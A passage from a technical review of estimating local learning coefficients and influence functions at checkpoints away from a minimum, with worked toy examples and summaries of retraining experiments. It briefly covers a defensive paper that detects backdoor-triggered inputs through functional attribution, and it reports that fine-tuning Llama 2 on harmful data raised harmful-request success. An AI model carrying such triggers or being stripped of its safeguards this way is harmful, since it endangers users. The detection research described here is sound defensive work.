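An estimate can also be negative at a true minimum because, as Lau and colleagues point out, the sampler may move into a neighbouring region where the loss is lower. Smaller steps or shorter chains make this less likely, but they can leave the neighbourhood poorly explored. A stronger pull (larger γ) also helps, but if it is too strong it overwhelms the loss gradient, and the samples no longer reflect the local geometry. They recommend keeping γ between 1 and 10, reducing the step size and lengthening the chain.

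On a slope, strengthening the pull shrinks both terms of the estimate. This moves the result towards zero, which makes the error less obvious but doesn't correct it. In the worked case, a radius of 0.01 gives −0.241, whereas a minimum with the same curvature would give 0.005.

In experiments on an image classifier, Lau and colleagues removed negative estimates and diverging chains by hand. They report that these cases were rare and that removing them only widened the error bars. But discarding negative estimates doesn't correct positive estimates that a slope has lowered.

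A slope can also appear because the sampler uses a different loss from the one used in training. In one set of runs, Lau and colleagues trained with a penalty on large weights and then sampled from the loss without it. Even a fully converged checkpoint has a non-zero gradient on the unpenalised loss, and this lowers its estimate. Their LLC estimates fell as the penalty grew stronger, and the slope term may explain part of that trend.

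### Choosing another reference loss

One correction keeps the sampler unchanged but subtracts a different reference loss. This adds t times the amount by which the checkpoint's loss exceeds the new reference. In the worked case, the minimum's loss is 0.125 below the checkpoint's, so using it as the reference adds 12.5 and raises the estimate to 3.375. This is positive but still far from 0.25, because the pull keeps the samples centred halfway between the checkpoint and the minimum.

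In a real network, nobody knows the loss at the bottom of the basin. Cai considers two substitutes. One is the lowest loss recorded along the sampled path. An average can't be lower than the minimum of the same numbers, so this version of the estimate is never negative, and a negative value can no longer serve as a warning. If the recorded losses are noisy, the lowest of them is also likely to be too low, and multiplying by t magnifies the error. With t = 10,000, a reference that is too low by 0.001 adds 10 to the estimate. In a network with many weights, a short path may also never get near the bottom, and the estimate then describes the spread of losses along the path.

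The other substitute is the loss at the final checkpoint. Each earlier estimate then includes t times the drop in loss between its checkpoint and the final one, so a plot of the estimates over training partly repeats the loss curve.

### Using the variance of the loss

Another estimator, which Toru Imai proposed in 2019, needs no reference loss. At a minimum, the volume of weights with an excess loss below s is proportional to s^LLC, apart from a possible logarithmic factor. Ignoring that factor and the pull, the excess loss of the samples has a density proportional to

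s^(LLC − 1) · exp(−ts)

This is a gamma distribution with mean LLC/t and variance LLC/t². The standard estimator multiplies the mean by t, while Imai's multiplies the variance by t². Adding a constant to every loss doesn't change the variance, so Imai's estimator doesn't require the unknown minimum loss. Imai proved that the estimate converges to the learning coefficient under the assumptions of singular learning theory. Cai explains that interpreting it as an LLC also requires a stationary checkpoint and samples that concentrate in the intended region as t grows.

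The variance still responds to the slope. On a linear loss, the variance of g·x is h²|g|², so the estimate is t²h²|g|². This has the same size as the standard estimate but the opposite sign. For a quadratic loss, each direction contributes

½(tH/a)² + t²g²/(h⁴a³)

In the worked case this is 0.125 + 3.125 = 3.25, compared with 0.125 when the gradient is zero. When the radius is small, the curvature term shrinks in proportion to h⁴ and the slope term only in proportion to h², so a variance estimate with a strong pull mostly measures the squared gradient.

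The table repeats the worked case with different radii.

| Radius h | Standard estimate | With the minimum's loss as reference | Variance estimate | Standard estimate if g = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.241 | 12.259 | 0.243 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | −9.125 | 3.375 | 3.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | −12.004 | 0.496 | 0.493 | 0.495 |
| No pull | −12 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With a weak pull, both alternatives approach the correct value for the minimum because the sampler has left the checkpoint and moved down to the minimum. In a real network, where the sampler ends up may depend on the chain length and step size. Cai therefore treats h as part of what the estimator measures and recommends checking whether a pattern persists across several radii.

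Getting the values for zero gradient requires subtracting g·x both from the loss the sampler uses and from each sampled loss before computing the variance. In the worked case, subtracting it only from the sampled losses again gives exactly 3.25. The samples are centred at x = −0.25, where the full loss has slope 0.25 and the remaining part, ½x², has slope −0.25, so both vary by the same amount. Cai tried subtracting the linear part after sampling and concluded that the remainder isn't an estimate of curvature.

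### Subtracting mini-batch noise

Imai's derivation uses the loss on the full dataset, but computing this for every sample is slow, so people use random batches. Batch noise inflates the variance of the recorded losses, though it mostly averages out of their mean. If each recorded loss averages N independent batches, and a single batch has noise variance σ², the noise adds t²σ²/N to the estimate. With t = 10,000, σ = 0.002 and N = 64, the noise adds 6.25, far above the true LLC of ½ in the toy problems where Cai uses these settings.

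Cai's Shift-Invariant Variance Estimator (SIVE) measures the noise by evaluating the same weights on several batches. Any differences between those evaluations must come from the batches, because the weights are identical. SIVE subtracts this part from the variance between sampled weights:

t² × (variance of the batch averages between weights − average variance within weights/N)

Cai proves that, for any fixed set of visited weights, the expected result is t² times the variance of their true losses. The proof doesn't assume a minimum or a converged sampler, but it does require the losses to be evaluated on fresh batches, independent of those that drive the sampler. The standard LLC code doesn't meet this condition because it uses the same batches for both to save computation. The corrected value can fall below zero by chance, and replacing negative values with zero biases the estimate upwards.

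This correction addresses only evaluation noise. It does not remove the slope term or the sampler's errors from finite steps and noisy gradients. In Cai's experiments, the correction was large enough to change the shape of the curve over training.

### Sampling at right angles to the gradient

Another approach is to stop the sampler from moving downhill. In a study of small networks trained on modular addition, researchers restricted the sampler to directions perpendicular to the gradient at the checkpoint. That gradient has no component in these directions, so the checkpoint is a stationary point of the restricted loss.

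The estimate now describes one fewer direction. With only one weight, no direction is left and the estimate is zero. The checkpoint may still be a saddle or a maximum within the slice, because the restriction doesn't remove negative curvature.

The result also depends on the coordinates. For example, the loss v + ½u² has a gradient along v at u = v = 0, and the perpendicular slice is the basin ½u², whose LLC is ½. Replacing v with the new coordinate v′ = v + u² changes the loss to v′ − ½u², and the perpendicular slice now has a maximum at the same point. Both coordinate systems describe the same model, and their axes coincide at the checkpoint. The estimate therefore describes the loss in the chosen weights, though it may still be useful for comparing checkpoints of one network. The researchers treat it as an ad hoc measure without a known theoretical value.

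### Relabelling the data with the model's outputs

One can also change the data so that the checkpoint becomes a minimum. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, use data of this kind to test the LLC estimator, mainly on deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several weight matrices in a row. They draw a network's weights at random and generate the labels from that network, so those weights are a global minimum. The same construction works at a training checkpoint if we replace the training labels with the checkpoint's own outputs. For squared error, the sampled loss becomes

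average of ½|f(v, xᵢ) − f(w, xᵢ)|²

where w is the checkpoint and v is the sampled weights. This loss is never negative and is zero at v = w, so the checkpoint is a global minimum however far training still has to go. The PBRF uses the model's own predictions in a similar way.

On the relabelled data, the LLC exists and the slope term is gone, but the real labels affect the result only through the checkpoint. The LLC measures how many nearby weights compute almost the same function as the checkpoint on these inputs. This is a sensible measure of the function's complexity for this architecture, but it isn't a property of the training loss.

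The toy network with output w² and target 1 illustrates the difference. Its training loss has a maximum at w = 0. Relabelling replaces the target with the network's output there, which is 0, so the loss becomes ¼w⁴, which has a minimum at w = 0 with an LLC of ¼. A relabelled estimate therefore can't show whether the checkpoint was at a minimum, at a maximum or on a slope of the training loss.

Furman and Lau test the estimator on deep linear networks because a formula gives their exact learning coefficient from the layer widths and the rank of the overall matrix. The formula gives the smallest LLC among the global minima. They expect this to be close to the LLC at the minimum they measure, but they don't know for certain. At a checkpoint in the middle of training, the overall matrix may have full rank only because of many tiny singular values. The exact coefficient counts all of them, but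 an estimator at finite t may not detect them.

### Minima for a simplified data distribution

Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, use this limited resolution to explain why LLC estimates can be reliable at checkpoints that aren't strict minima. They study models that predict token sequences, such as language models, and break the data distribution into modes. Each mode has a strength and links a pattern of contexts to a pattern of continuations. Dropping the weak modes leaves a simplified distribution, called the effective distribution.

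LLC estimates have been shown to be insensitive to modes below a threshold that depends on the data. In practice, the estimate describes the loss on an effective distribution, which leaves out those modes. A model that has learned the strong patterns and is still learning the weak ones could be at a minimum of this simpler loss while the gradient of the full loss is not zero.

This can happen in the toy network if its target is 0.0001 instead of 1. The loss then has minima at w = 0.01 and w = −0.01, each with an LLC of ½, and a maximum at w = 0. If we simplify the target to 0, w = 0 becomes a minimum with an LLC of ¼. With t = 10,000 and no pull, the estimator at w = 0 returns 0.248 on the original loss, because the samples spread over a distance of about 0.08 and the two minima barely affect the estimate. With t = 10 billion, the samples concentrate around those minima, and the estimate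 at w = 0 is about −24.5.

The argument requires that the model's gradients respond only weakly to the small modes, that the neglected modes be below the threshold for the chosen t, and that the checkpoint be close to a minimum of the simplified loss. The last condition is a separate fact about training. It fails for a model that has only half learned a strong pattern, and for one that a high learning rate keeps well above the bottom of its basin.

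Chen and Murfet describe the inverse temperature as setting the resolution. They also note that users often depart from β = 1/log n because the sampler behaves better at other values, so the resolution is partly chosen for convenience. A clearly negative estimate is evidence against applying the argument at that setting, because the sampler has found lower losses that matter at the chosen t. A positive estimate is weaker evidence for applying it, since curvature in other directions can outweigh a slope.

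### Bayesian influence functions

Localised sampling can also estimate influence. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, ask how the average of some quantity over the sampled weights changes when one training example counts for more. Let q be that quantity, for example the loss on a test question, and let bᵢ be the weight of example i in the total loss. The sampling density contains the factor exp(−bᵢℓᵢ), so differentiating the average of q gives

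∂E[q]/∂bᵢ = −(E[ℓᵢq] − E[ℓᵢ]E[q]) = −Cov(ℓᵢ, q)

The influence is therefore minus the covariance between the example's loss and q. The derivation never sets a gradient to zero, and Kreer and colleagues say the definition is "not restricted to local minima".

In practice, the sampler starts from a checkpoint and records the losses on the chosen training examples and test questions at each step. The covariances of these losses give all the scores at once, without a Hessian or its inverse. Each recorded loss is for a single example, so it doesn't contain the batch noise that SIVE removes, but the sampler's steps still use noisy batch gradients.

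A quadratic calculation shows what the gradient does to these scores. The density is

exp(−n(g·x + ½x·Hx) − (γ/2)|x|²)

If nH + γI is positive definite, this is a Gaussian with covariance Σ = (nH + γI)⁻¹ and centre μ = −nΣg. Suppose that ℓᵢ and q are linear in x, with gradients ∇ℓᵢ and ∇q. Then

−Cov(ℓᵢ, q) = −∇q·(nH + γI)⁻¹∇ℓᵢ

This is the damped influence function with damping γ/n, divided by n because bᵢ is a weight in the total loss, not the average. The gradient g appears only in the centre μ, and moving a Gaussian's centre doesn't change the covariance of linear functions. In this case the Bayesian score therefore equals the usual damped formula at any checkpoint and, like that formula, leaves out the correction for the Newton step.

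The correction returns if the example's loss is curved. Keeping q linear and adding the curvature of ℓᵢ gives

−Cov(ℓᵢ, q) = −∇q·Σ[∇ℓᵢ + (∇²ℓᵢ)μ]

The bracket now contains the example's gradient at the centre of the samples. The result is the corrected influence formula from the previous section, with a damped Newton step. If q is also curved, its gradient is evaluated at the centre too, and the spread of the samples adds a further term.

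The share of the correction that appears depends on the pull γ. In the earlier model with two targets, 0 and 2, and a checkpoint at w = 3, the samples are centred at (2 + 3γ)/(2 + γ). The score for w, multiplied by −1, predicts the effect of removing target 2.

| Strength of the pull, γ | Centre of the samples | Predicted change in w |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 2.5 | +0.0625 |

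The prediction is −0.5 with no pull, matching the Newton-step correction, but with a strong pull it has the same sign as the uncorrected formula and the PBRF. The choice of γ therefore affects whether the score describes the current checkpoint or where further training would lead. Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that γ and β are part of the definition and that there is no rigorous account of how to choose them.

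Bayesian influence functions have one clear advantage when the Hessian has negative eigenvalues, because their sampling distribution exists even if nH + γI is not positive definite and the Gaussian calculation fails. The usual losses are never negative, so the pull guarantees that the distribution exists. In that case, however, the samples may spread well beyond the region where a quadratic describes the loss, and SGLD may explore the distribution poorly, which can make the covariances hard to estimate.

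The gradient matters even for a fully trained model if the sampler uses data other than the training data. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) looks for inputs that a network processes abnormally, such as images with a hidden trigger. It measures how strongly the loss on a new input varies together with losses on a small trusted dataset. The paper's theory approximates this covariance as a product of gradients weighted by (βH + γI)⁻¹, where H is the Hessian of the total trusted loss. The model wasn't necessarily trained on the trusted data, so the gradient of that loss need not be zero. If the losses are nearly linear over the sampled region, the gradient only shifts the centre of the samples and the approximation still holds. If the losses are curved, the product should use the gradients at the new centre.

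## Retraining tests of influence functions computed at the final weights

Away from a minimum, the influence formula leaves out a term that depends on the example. The derivations don't show how much the omission matters in a real network, so researchers retrain without an example and compare the result with the formula's prediction. Retraining also violates other assumptions behind the formula, which makes it hard to tell how much of the error comes from the non-zero gradient.

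For logistic regression with a weight penalty, influence functions predict the results of retraining closely. In 2020, Samyadeep Basu and colleagues reported that these predictions often fail for neural networks, and called influence estimates fragile. According to Wei and colleagues' summary of that work, accuracy fell as networks became deeper and wider, and when training used no weight decay. Basu and colleagues measured an example's effect by continuing to train without it, but did not subtract the effect of the extra training.

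### Five sources of mismatch

Bae and colleagues measured the five changes listed earlier by repeating the same removal in a series of runs.

| Run | Starts from | Minimises | Difference from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold-start retraining | Initial weights | Training loss without the example | |
| Warm-start retraining | Checkpoint | The same loss | Warm-start gap |
| Damped retraining | Checkpoint | The same loss, plus a penalty for moving away from the checkpoint | Proximity gap |
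| PBRF | Checkpoint | Changes to the checkpoint's predictions, minus 1/n of the example's loss, plus the same penalty | Non-convergence gap |
| Linearised PBRF | Checkpoint | A quadratic approximation of the PBRF objective | Linearisation error |
| Influence estimate | Checkpoint | The same approximation, solved by an iterative algorithm without training | Solver error |

The warm-start gap exists because a network has many minima, and the one that training reaches depends on where it starts. Logistic regression with a weight penalty has only one minimum, so the gap disappears.

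For each network, Bae and colleagues removed 20 randomly chosen training examples, one at a time. If the original training took K epochs, the runs from the checkpoint took another K/2 epochs and the cold-start run took 3K/2. The cold-start run used the original batch order for its first K epochs to reduce noise. They measured the size of each part as the Euclidean distance between two networks' outputs, averaged over the training inputs.

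| Model and data | Warm-start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two medical datasets | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Multilayer perceptron (MLP), FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
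| Two-layer transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

Non-convergence is the largest part of the discrepancy for the transformer, a small language model that Bae and colleagues trained for only 10 epochs because it soon began to overfit. However, it exceeds the warm-start gap by less than the reported spread of ±5.1 in that gap. For the autoencoder and the FashionMNIST network, the choice of starting weights matters more than non-convergence.

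The five steps can point in different directions and partly cancel, so the sum of these numbers is only an upper limit on the distance between cold-start retraining and the influence estimate.

The non-convergence gap also includes movement unrelated to the removed example. In the earlier model with targets 0 and 2 and a checkpoint at w = 3, training on both targets moves the output from 3 to 1. The PBRF with nothing removed stays at 3, so the gap is 2 even though no example is missing. A large gap therefore shows that training had not converged at the checkpoint, which isn't evidence that the formula ranks examples wrongly.

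### Correlations with retraining

Bae and colleagues also compared predicted and actual changes in test loss, which is closer to how people use influence scores. The table gives Pearson correlations for networks trained on 10% of MNIST.

| Network | Cold-start retraining | Warm-start retraining | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
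| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The estimates follow the PBRF closely and have no consistent relation to either kind of retraining. The individual retraining correlations are imprecise. If each uses the 20 removals, sampling error alone means the true value behind the MLP's 0.22 could be anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.60. The −0.55 is even less reliable. The rank correlation for the same comparison is 0.01, which suggests that one or two removals largely determine the Pearson correlation, and an appendix gives −0.10 for what appears to be the same test.

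Bae and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes closer to isolating the effect of non-convergence. They continued training from the checkpoint twice, once with all the data and once without the example. They then added the difference between the two sets of final weights to the checkpoint and measured the test loss there. Influence estimates, here computed with the full Hessian, agreed much better with this result than with ordinary warm-start retraining.

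| Data (all MLPs) | Warm-start retraining | Difference between two runs | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| MNIST | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.91 |

Some of the improvement probably comes from measuring the test loss near the checkpoint, where its gradient is close to the one in the influence formula. Bae and colleagues measure it there because they remove the effect of longer training by subtracting weights rather than losses. For a single test example, subtracting the same change in loss from every score can't alter a correlation. The results show that, in these small networks, the term missing from the formula was not large enough to change the ranking much.

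None of this makes the formula better at predicting the results of cold-start retraining, where its correlations in the same experiments are between −0.19 and −0.01. A converged network can still have a warm-start gap. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) also treats non-convergence and the warm-start gap as separate large sources of error, and suggests averaging over several trained networks to reduce the warm-start gap.

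Bae and colleagues also varied the original training of an MNIST network from 100 to 9,000 epochs, and the non-convergence gap shrank as training got longer. This decrease is almost guaranteed, because a network that has nearly stopped changing moves little when training continues. The smaller gap is weaker evidence that longer training improves the predictions for individual examples.

Stronger weight decay reduced all five parts. More damping reduced the solver and linearisation errors but increased the proximity gap. Removing more examples at once sharply increased the linearisation error. Influence estimates can therefore match retraining poorly for reasons that more training would not fix.

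Scores that match retraining poorly can still be useful. In another test, Bae and colleagues gave 10% of the MNIST examples random labels, then used the PBRF to score each example's effect on its own loss. By inspecting the 20% of examples with the highest scores, they found more than 80% of the wrong labels. Influence functions gave similar results.

### Predictions fade as training continues

Schioppa and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to the divergence of model weights that their upper bound allows. They tested this on a BERT language model fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews and on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. Starting from an intermediate checkpoint, they upweighted 16 training examples and compared the result with a run on the original loss. Both runs used the same batches in the same order and the same random choices elsewhere, so any difference between them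 came from the upweighting.

The distance between the weights grew exponentially with the sum of the step sizes, quickly at first and then more slowly. The fitted growth rates were between 30 and 130. At a rate of 30, each additional 0.1 of summed step size multiplies the distance by about 20. The theoretical exponential bound was therefore realistic for these networks.

They then measured how this affects predictions. They chose 32 training examples and 16 test examples, reduced the weight of one training example at a time, and continued training. At each step they compared the influence scores from the starting checkpoint with the differences in test loss between the reweighted and ordinary runs. They repeated the experiment nine times with different examples.

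For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps, then fell quickly and fluctuated around zero. For the ResNet, it was never as high and fell steadily. Training longer can't by itself explain the decline, because each comparison subtracts an ordinary run of the same length.

This doesn't rule out non-convergence as an underlying cause. Suppose the loss has curvature h along some direction and the reweighting adds a constant slope εc. With step size η, the gap x between the two runs changes at each step to

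x_next = (1 − ηh)x − ηεc

If ηh is between 0 and 2, the gap settles at −εc/h, which is the influence formula. If h is negative, the gap grows without limit. At a step size of 0.1 and a curvature of −5, it soon grows by half at every step. The gap also grows if h exceeds 2/η, the stability limit for gradient descent. Neither kind of growth occurs in a network that has settled at a minimum.

The convergence theorem by Mlodozeniec and colleagues applies when training settles at a minimum, provided that the distance from the minimum, summed over time, is finite. Schioppa and colleagues started their divergence test partway through training, so it does not show how fast the runs would separate after convergence. Their experiments identify diverging weights as the immediate cause of the fading, but do not establish how much of the divergence comes from starting away from a minimum.

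Schioppa and colleagues also used the scores to correct wrong predictions. For each one, they relabelled the 50 training examples that most supported it and fine-tuned for at most 50 steps. For BERT, this corrected far more errors than relabelling random examples with the same predicted label. For the ResNet, whose scores had predicted loss changes less well, it raised the success rate by only 2%.

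### Further training as a standard

Wei and colleagues propose further training for users who have downloaded a finished model and can't repeat its original training. These users can't measure how much an example contributed to the model, but they can measure how sensitive the model is to that example from now on. In the experiments, Wei and colleagues remove each tested training example in turn, continue training without it, and average the resulting test loss over 100 random seeds to reduce the effect of batch order. An example's score is the average test loss after its removal minus the average across all removals. This subtraction cancels most of the effect of training longer, which changes all of these losses in much the same way.

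The first attempt subtracted the loss of a run on the full dataset, the more obvious choice, but on some datasets this left an offset that changed from epoch to epoch. Subtracting the average over removals eliminates the offset but forces the scores to average zero. The scores can then rank the tested examples against each other, but they no longer show whether removing a typical example helps or harms.

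Dropping an example from its batch affects only one step per epoch, so the result depends on when the example appears. To avoid this, Wei and colleagues follow Schioppa and colleagues and remove the example by subtracting 1/n of its loss at every step.

Wei and colleagues ran experiments with small networks on four tabular datasets, a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and BERT on film reviews. They tested 100 training examples for each tabular dataset and 50 for each of the other two. They measured agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of scores are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated.

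- The dot product of the training and test gradients, with no Hessian at all, gave some of the highest similarities at first. They declined as training continued.
- Influence functions computed with iterative solvers held steady or improved, but never reached the best early values of the dot product.
- Using the full Hessian was consistently worse than using the Gauss–Newton matrix.
- All methods did much worse on CIFAR-10 and film reviews than on the tabular data.

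The recursion for the gap explains the early success of the dot product. Starting from zero, the gap after t steps is

−εc[1 − (1 − ηh)ᵗ]/h

While ηth is small, the gap is close to −ηtεc whatever the curvature, so the Hessian isn't needed. The gap approaches −εc/h only when ηth is large. A high initial similarity for the dot product is therefore largely expected after a few small gradient steps, and doesn't show that the dot product would predict the result of a long training run.

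Damping has a similar effect to early stopping, as Bae and colleagues point out. The damped formula gives −εc/(h + λ), which roughly matches a run of t steps if λ is near 1/(ηt). This may be why Wei and colleagues found better agreement with a damping of 0.01 than with 0.001.

The recursion treats the example's gradient c as constant. At a non-stationary checkpoint, c changes as the weights move, and the scores in this comparison don't include the Newton-step correction for that change. Wei and colleagues suggest that distance from a stationary point may explain why the dot product fades faster on some datasets than others, but their results don't show how much of the error comes from that distance.

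Batch noise caused a measurable part of the mismatch. Averaging over more seeds raised the best similarity in every case, and most of the gain came from the first 10 to 20 seeds. On film reviews, almost all the scores from further training were near zero, and only one or two examples had a clear effect. The gradient-based methods reproduced this pattern poorly.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether further training itself gives useful scores. They flipped the labels of 20% of the tested examples and checked how often a flipped example scored above an unflipped one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. After one epoch, the rate was 99.5% for film reviews, 76% for a credit dataset and 63% for a census dataset.

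On the Concrete and Energy data, they also retrained from scratch, leaving out one example at a time. The gradient-based scores were nearly uncorrelated with those results, although some had closely matched the results of further training. A good match with further training therefore supports claims about how the current model would respond to more training, but not about how an example affected the model during its original training.

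### Fine-tuned language models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested Llama 2 and Mistral, each with 7 billion weights. They fine-tuned both models with LoRA, which trains small additions to the weight matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Their main measure is whether the highest-scoring training example belongs to the same category as the test example.

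On a task with ten kinds of sentence transformation, the gradient dot product picked the right category for Llama 2 14% of the time. DataInf, an approximate influence function, was right 39% of the time, and comparing the model's internal representations of the two examples was right 100% of the time. On arithmetic problems, every method was right at least 98% of the time.

Li and colleagues then repeated the test at checkpoints throughout fine-tuning. The representation method stayed accurate as the models converged, while DataInf and the dot product remained poor and unstable. This result is compatible with the claim that convergence helps, because the two studies measured different things. Bae and colleagues measured how far a network moves when training continues, whereas Li and colleagues measured whether a method retrieves examples of the expected category. An example can belong to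 that category without having had much effect on the model.

Convergence could even make retrieval harder. When a model fits an example well, that example's gradient is close to zero, so a few badly fitted examples can dominate the ranking whatever their category. In the pre-training experiments in *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) scale all gradients to the same length to prevent this.

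The gradient also may not have reached zero at these checkpoints. Li and colleagues judged convergence by the training and validation losses, and the weights kept moving after those had levelled off. They mention inconsistent gradient directions near a minimum as a possible reason for the instability, but don't estimate how much of the error this causes.

They propose two other causes, and neither argument is fully convincing. The first is that the Hessian has low rank, so damping makes its inverse almost a multiple of the identity matrix and the influence formula reduces to a dot product. The similar results of the two methods fit this explanation. But low rank is not enough, because damping of 0.1 gives an inverse of 0.91 along a direction with curvature 1 and 10 along flat directions. With the Gauss–Newton matrix, the training gradients lie in the directions that have curvature, where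 the inverse differs most from its value in flat directions.

The second is that weight changes don't track behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmful or harmless data moved its weights the same distance, about 0.13, but the success rate of harmful requests rose by 90.7 percentage points with the harmful data and 0.2 with the harmless data. However, an influence score on a test loss depends on the direction of the weight change as well as its length, so equal distances don't show that the score would fail to reflect the difference in behaviour.

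In one experiment, they fine-tuned new models on the examples that each method selected. On emotion classification and sentence transformation, examples chosen using representations produced better models than those chosen using influence functions. On arithmetic, all the selections worked about equally well. The poor performance of influence functions on the first two tasks is therefore not only an artefact of scoring by category, though the experiment didn't vary how close the models were to convergence.

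### Tests that vary the checkpoint directly

Recent work still describes convergence as a condition for reliable influence estimates. For example, *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models* (2026) says they are most reliable when the loss is strongly convex and the gradient is zero. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of training time by computing scores at checkpoints from different epochs and comparing them with results from retrained models.

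The experiments used an MLP on MNIST, a ResNet-9 on a two-class version of CIFAR-10, and GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. In each experiment, 50 models were trained on random subsets of the data. Each model's performance on a test example was predicted by adding up the scores of the training examples in its subset, and the predictions were compared with the actual results by rank correlation. Removing many examples at once gives a stronger signal than removing one, but the test assumes that the examples' effects add up.

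The choice of epoch changed the results considerably, and later epochs were not always better. Epoch 5 was the best setting for the MNIST network but a poor one for the ResNet. Wang and colleagues call the decline at later epochs counter-intuitive and do not identify its cause.

Damping is one possible explanation. Some of the methods they tested replace the Hessian with an average of products of gradients. If training makes every gradient ten times smaller, this matrix becomes a hundred times smaller, so a fixed damping constant becomes a hundred times larger relative to it. Wang and colleagues found that raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the correlation for one influence method. A comparison of epochs at fixed damping may therefore partly measure how well the damping suits each checkpoint. To isolate the effect of convergence, an experimenter would need to retune the damping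 at each checkpoint and record the gradient norm, since the number of epochs is only a rough guide to that norm.

These results are good evidence against using the last checkpoint by default. They are weaker evidence against the theory, because the comparison models are trained from scratch, so the comparison includes the warm-start gap, which training to convergence doesn't remove.

Influence scores computed at unfinished checkpoints do better when they are tested with shorter interventions. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025), the measured influence of a "dog" example on a "cat" example peaked partway through training, and briefly removing the dog example made the largest difference at about the same point. This is a single illustrative case, but it fits Schioppa and colleagues' finding that scores predict best over a few steps. The stage of training also matters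 for methods that use several checkpoints. In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026), an approximation for a small language model had a correlation of about 0.6 with the exact values early in training, and agreed better later, when the weights changed less between checkpoints.

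## Retraining tests of influence computed along the training path

The influence formula uses only the final weights, and its predictions often disagree with retraining. Unrolling differentiates through the recorded steps of training to estimate what the same run would have produced, after the same number of steps, if one example had counted for more or less. It doesn't require the gradient to be zero anywhere.

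### Carrying a change through each update

Suppose that training takes full-batch gradient steps from fixed initial weights, and that example z has an extra weight ε:

w_{t+1} = w_t − η[∇L(w_t) + ε∇ℓ(z, w_t)]

Let r_t be the derivative of w_t with respect to ε, at ε = 0. It starts at zero, because the initial weights don't depend on ε. Differentiating the update gives

r_{t+1} = (I − ηH_t)r_t − η∇ℓ(z, w_t)

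where H_t is the Hessian at w_t. The first term carries the accumulated change through the update, and the second adds the example's direct effect at this step. With mini-batches, H_t is the Hessian of the batch's loss, and the second term appears only when the batch contains z.

Removing the example (ε = −1/n) changes the weights after T steps by about −r_T/n. The dot product of this change with the gradient of a test loss at w_T predicts the change in that loss.

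### The effect of a limited number of steps

If the Hessian and the example's gradient stay the same throughout training, the recursion produces a geometric series. Removing the example then changes the weights by

(1/n)H⁻¹[I − (I − ηH)^T]∇ℓ

where the exponent T is the number of steps. Along a direction with curvature h, the series multiplies the example's gradient by [1 − (1 − ηh)^T]/h, apart from the factor 1/n. This is the factor found earlier for the gap between two runs. It gives a gradient dot product after a few steps and, where the gap settles, the influence function after many.

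The table gives the multipliers for η = 0.1 and T = 1,000. The last column uses an influence function with damping of 1/(ηT) = 0.01.

| Curvature | Unrolled series | Influence function | Damped influence function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 63 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.001 | 95 | 1,000 | 91 |
| 0 | 100 | undefined | 100 |
| −0.001 | 105 | −1,000 | 111 |

Along the direction with curvature 0.001, training is too short for the example to have its full effect, so the multiplier is about 95 instead of 1,000. A slightly negative curvature barely changes the unrolled result but reverses the sign of the undamped influence function. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses the match between unrolling and damped influence functions to derive the damping from the length of the run, instead of tuning it by hand.

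### When the example's gradient changes

The series treats the example's gradient as fixed, whereas the recursion recomputes it at each step. In the earlier model with output w and targets 0 and 2, suppose training starts at w = 9 with a step size of 0.5. The table compares three estimates of how removing target 2 would change w. The last column comes from repeating the run without that target, while keeping the other target's weight at one half.

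| Steps | Weight | Influence formula | Unrolling | Repeated run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | +1.5 | +1.75 | +1.75 |
| 2 | 3 | +0.5 | +1.63 | +2.06 |
| 4 | 1.5 | −0.25 | +0.53 | +1.35 |
| 6 | 1.125 | −0.44 | −0.12 | +0.48 |
| Many | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |

Unrolling is exact after one step because the first update is linear in ε. It then becomes less accurate because removing target 2 also halves the curvature, so the repeated run approaches its minimum more slowly. The derivative at ε = 0 captures only part of this slowdown, and by step 6 its estimate has the wrong sign.

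At w = 3, unrolling predicts an increase, but the Newton-step correction predicted a decrease of 0.5. They differ because unrolling predicts the result of stopping both runs after two steps, while the Newton-step correction predicts where the runs would end if they continued.

### Influence functions as the limit of a long run

In the last row, unrolling and the influence formula agree. The convergence theorem by Mlodozeniec and colleagues extends this agreement, apart from a component along flat directions, to losses that aren't convex. Its conditions are:

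- The loss has a bounded Hessian that doesn't change abruptly, and the same holds for the example's gradient.
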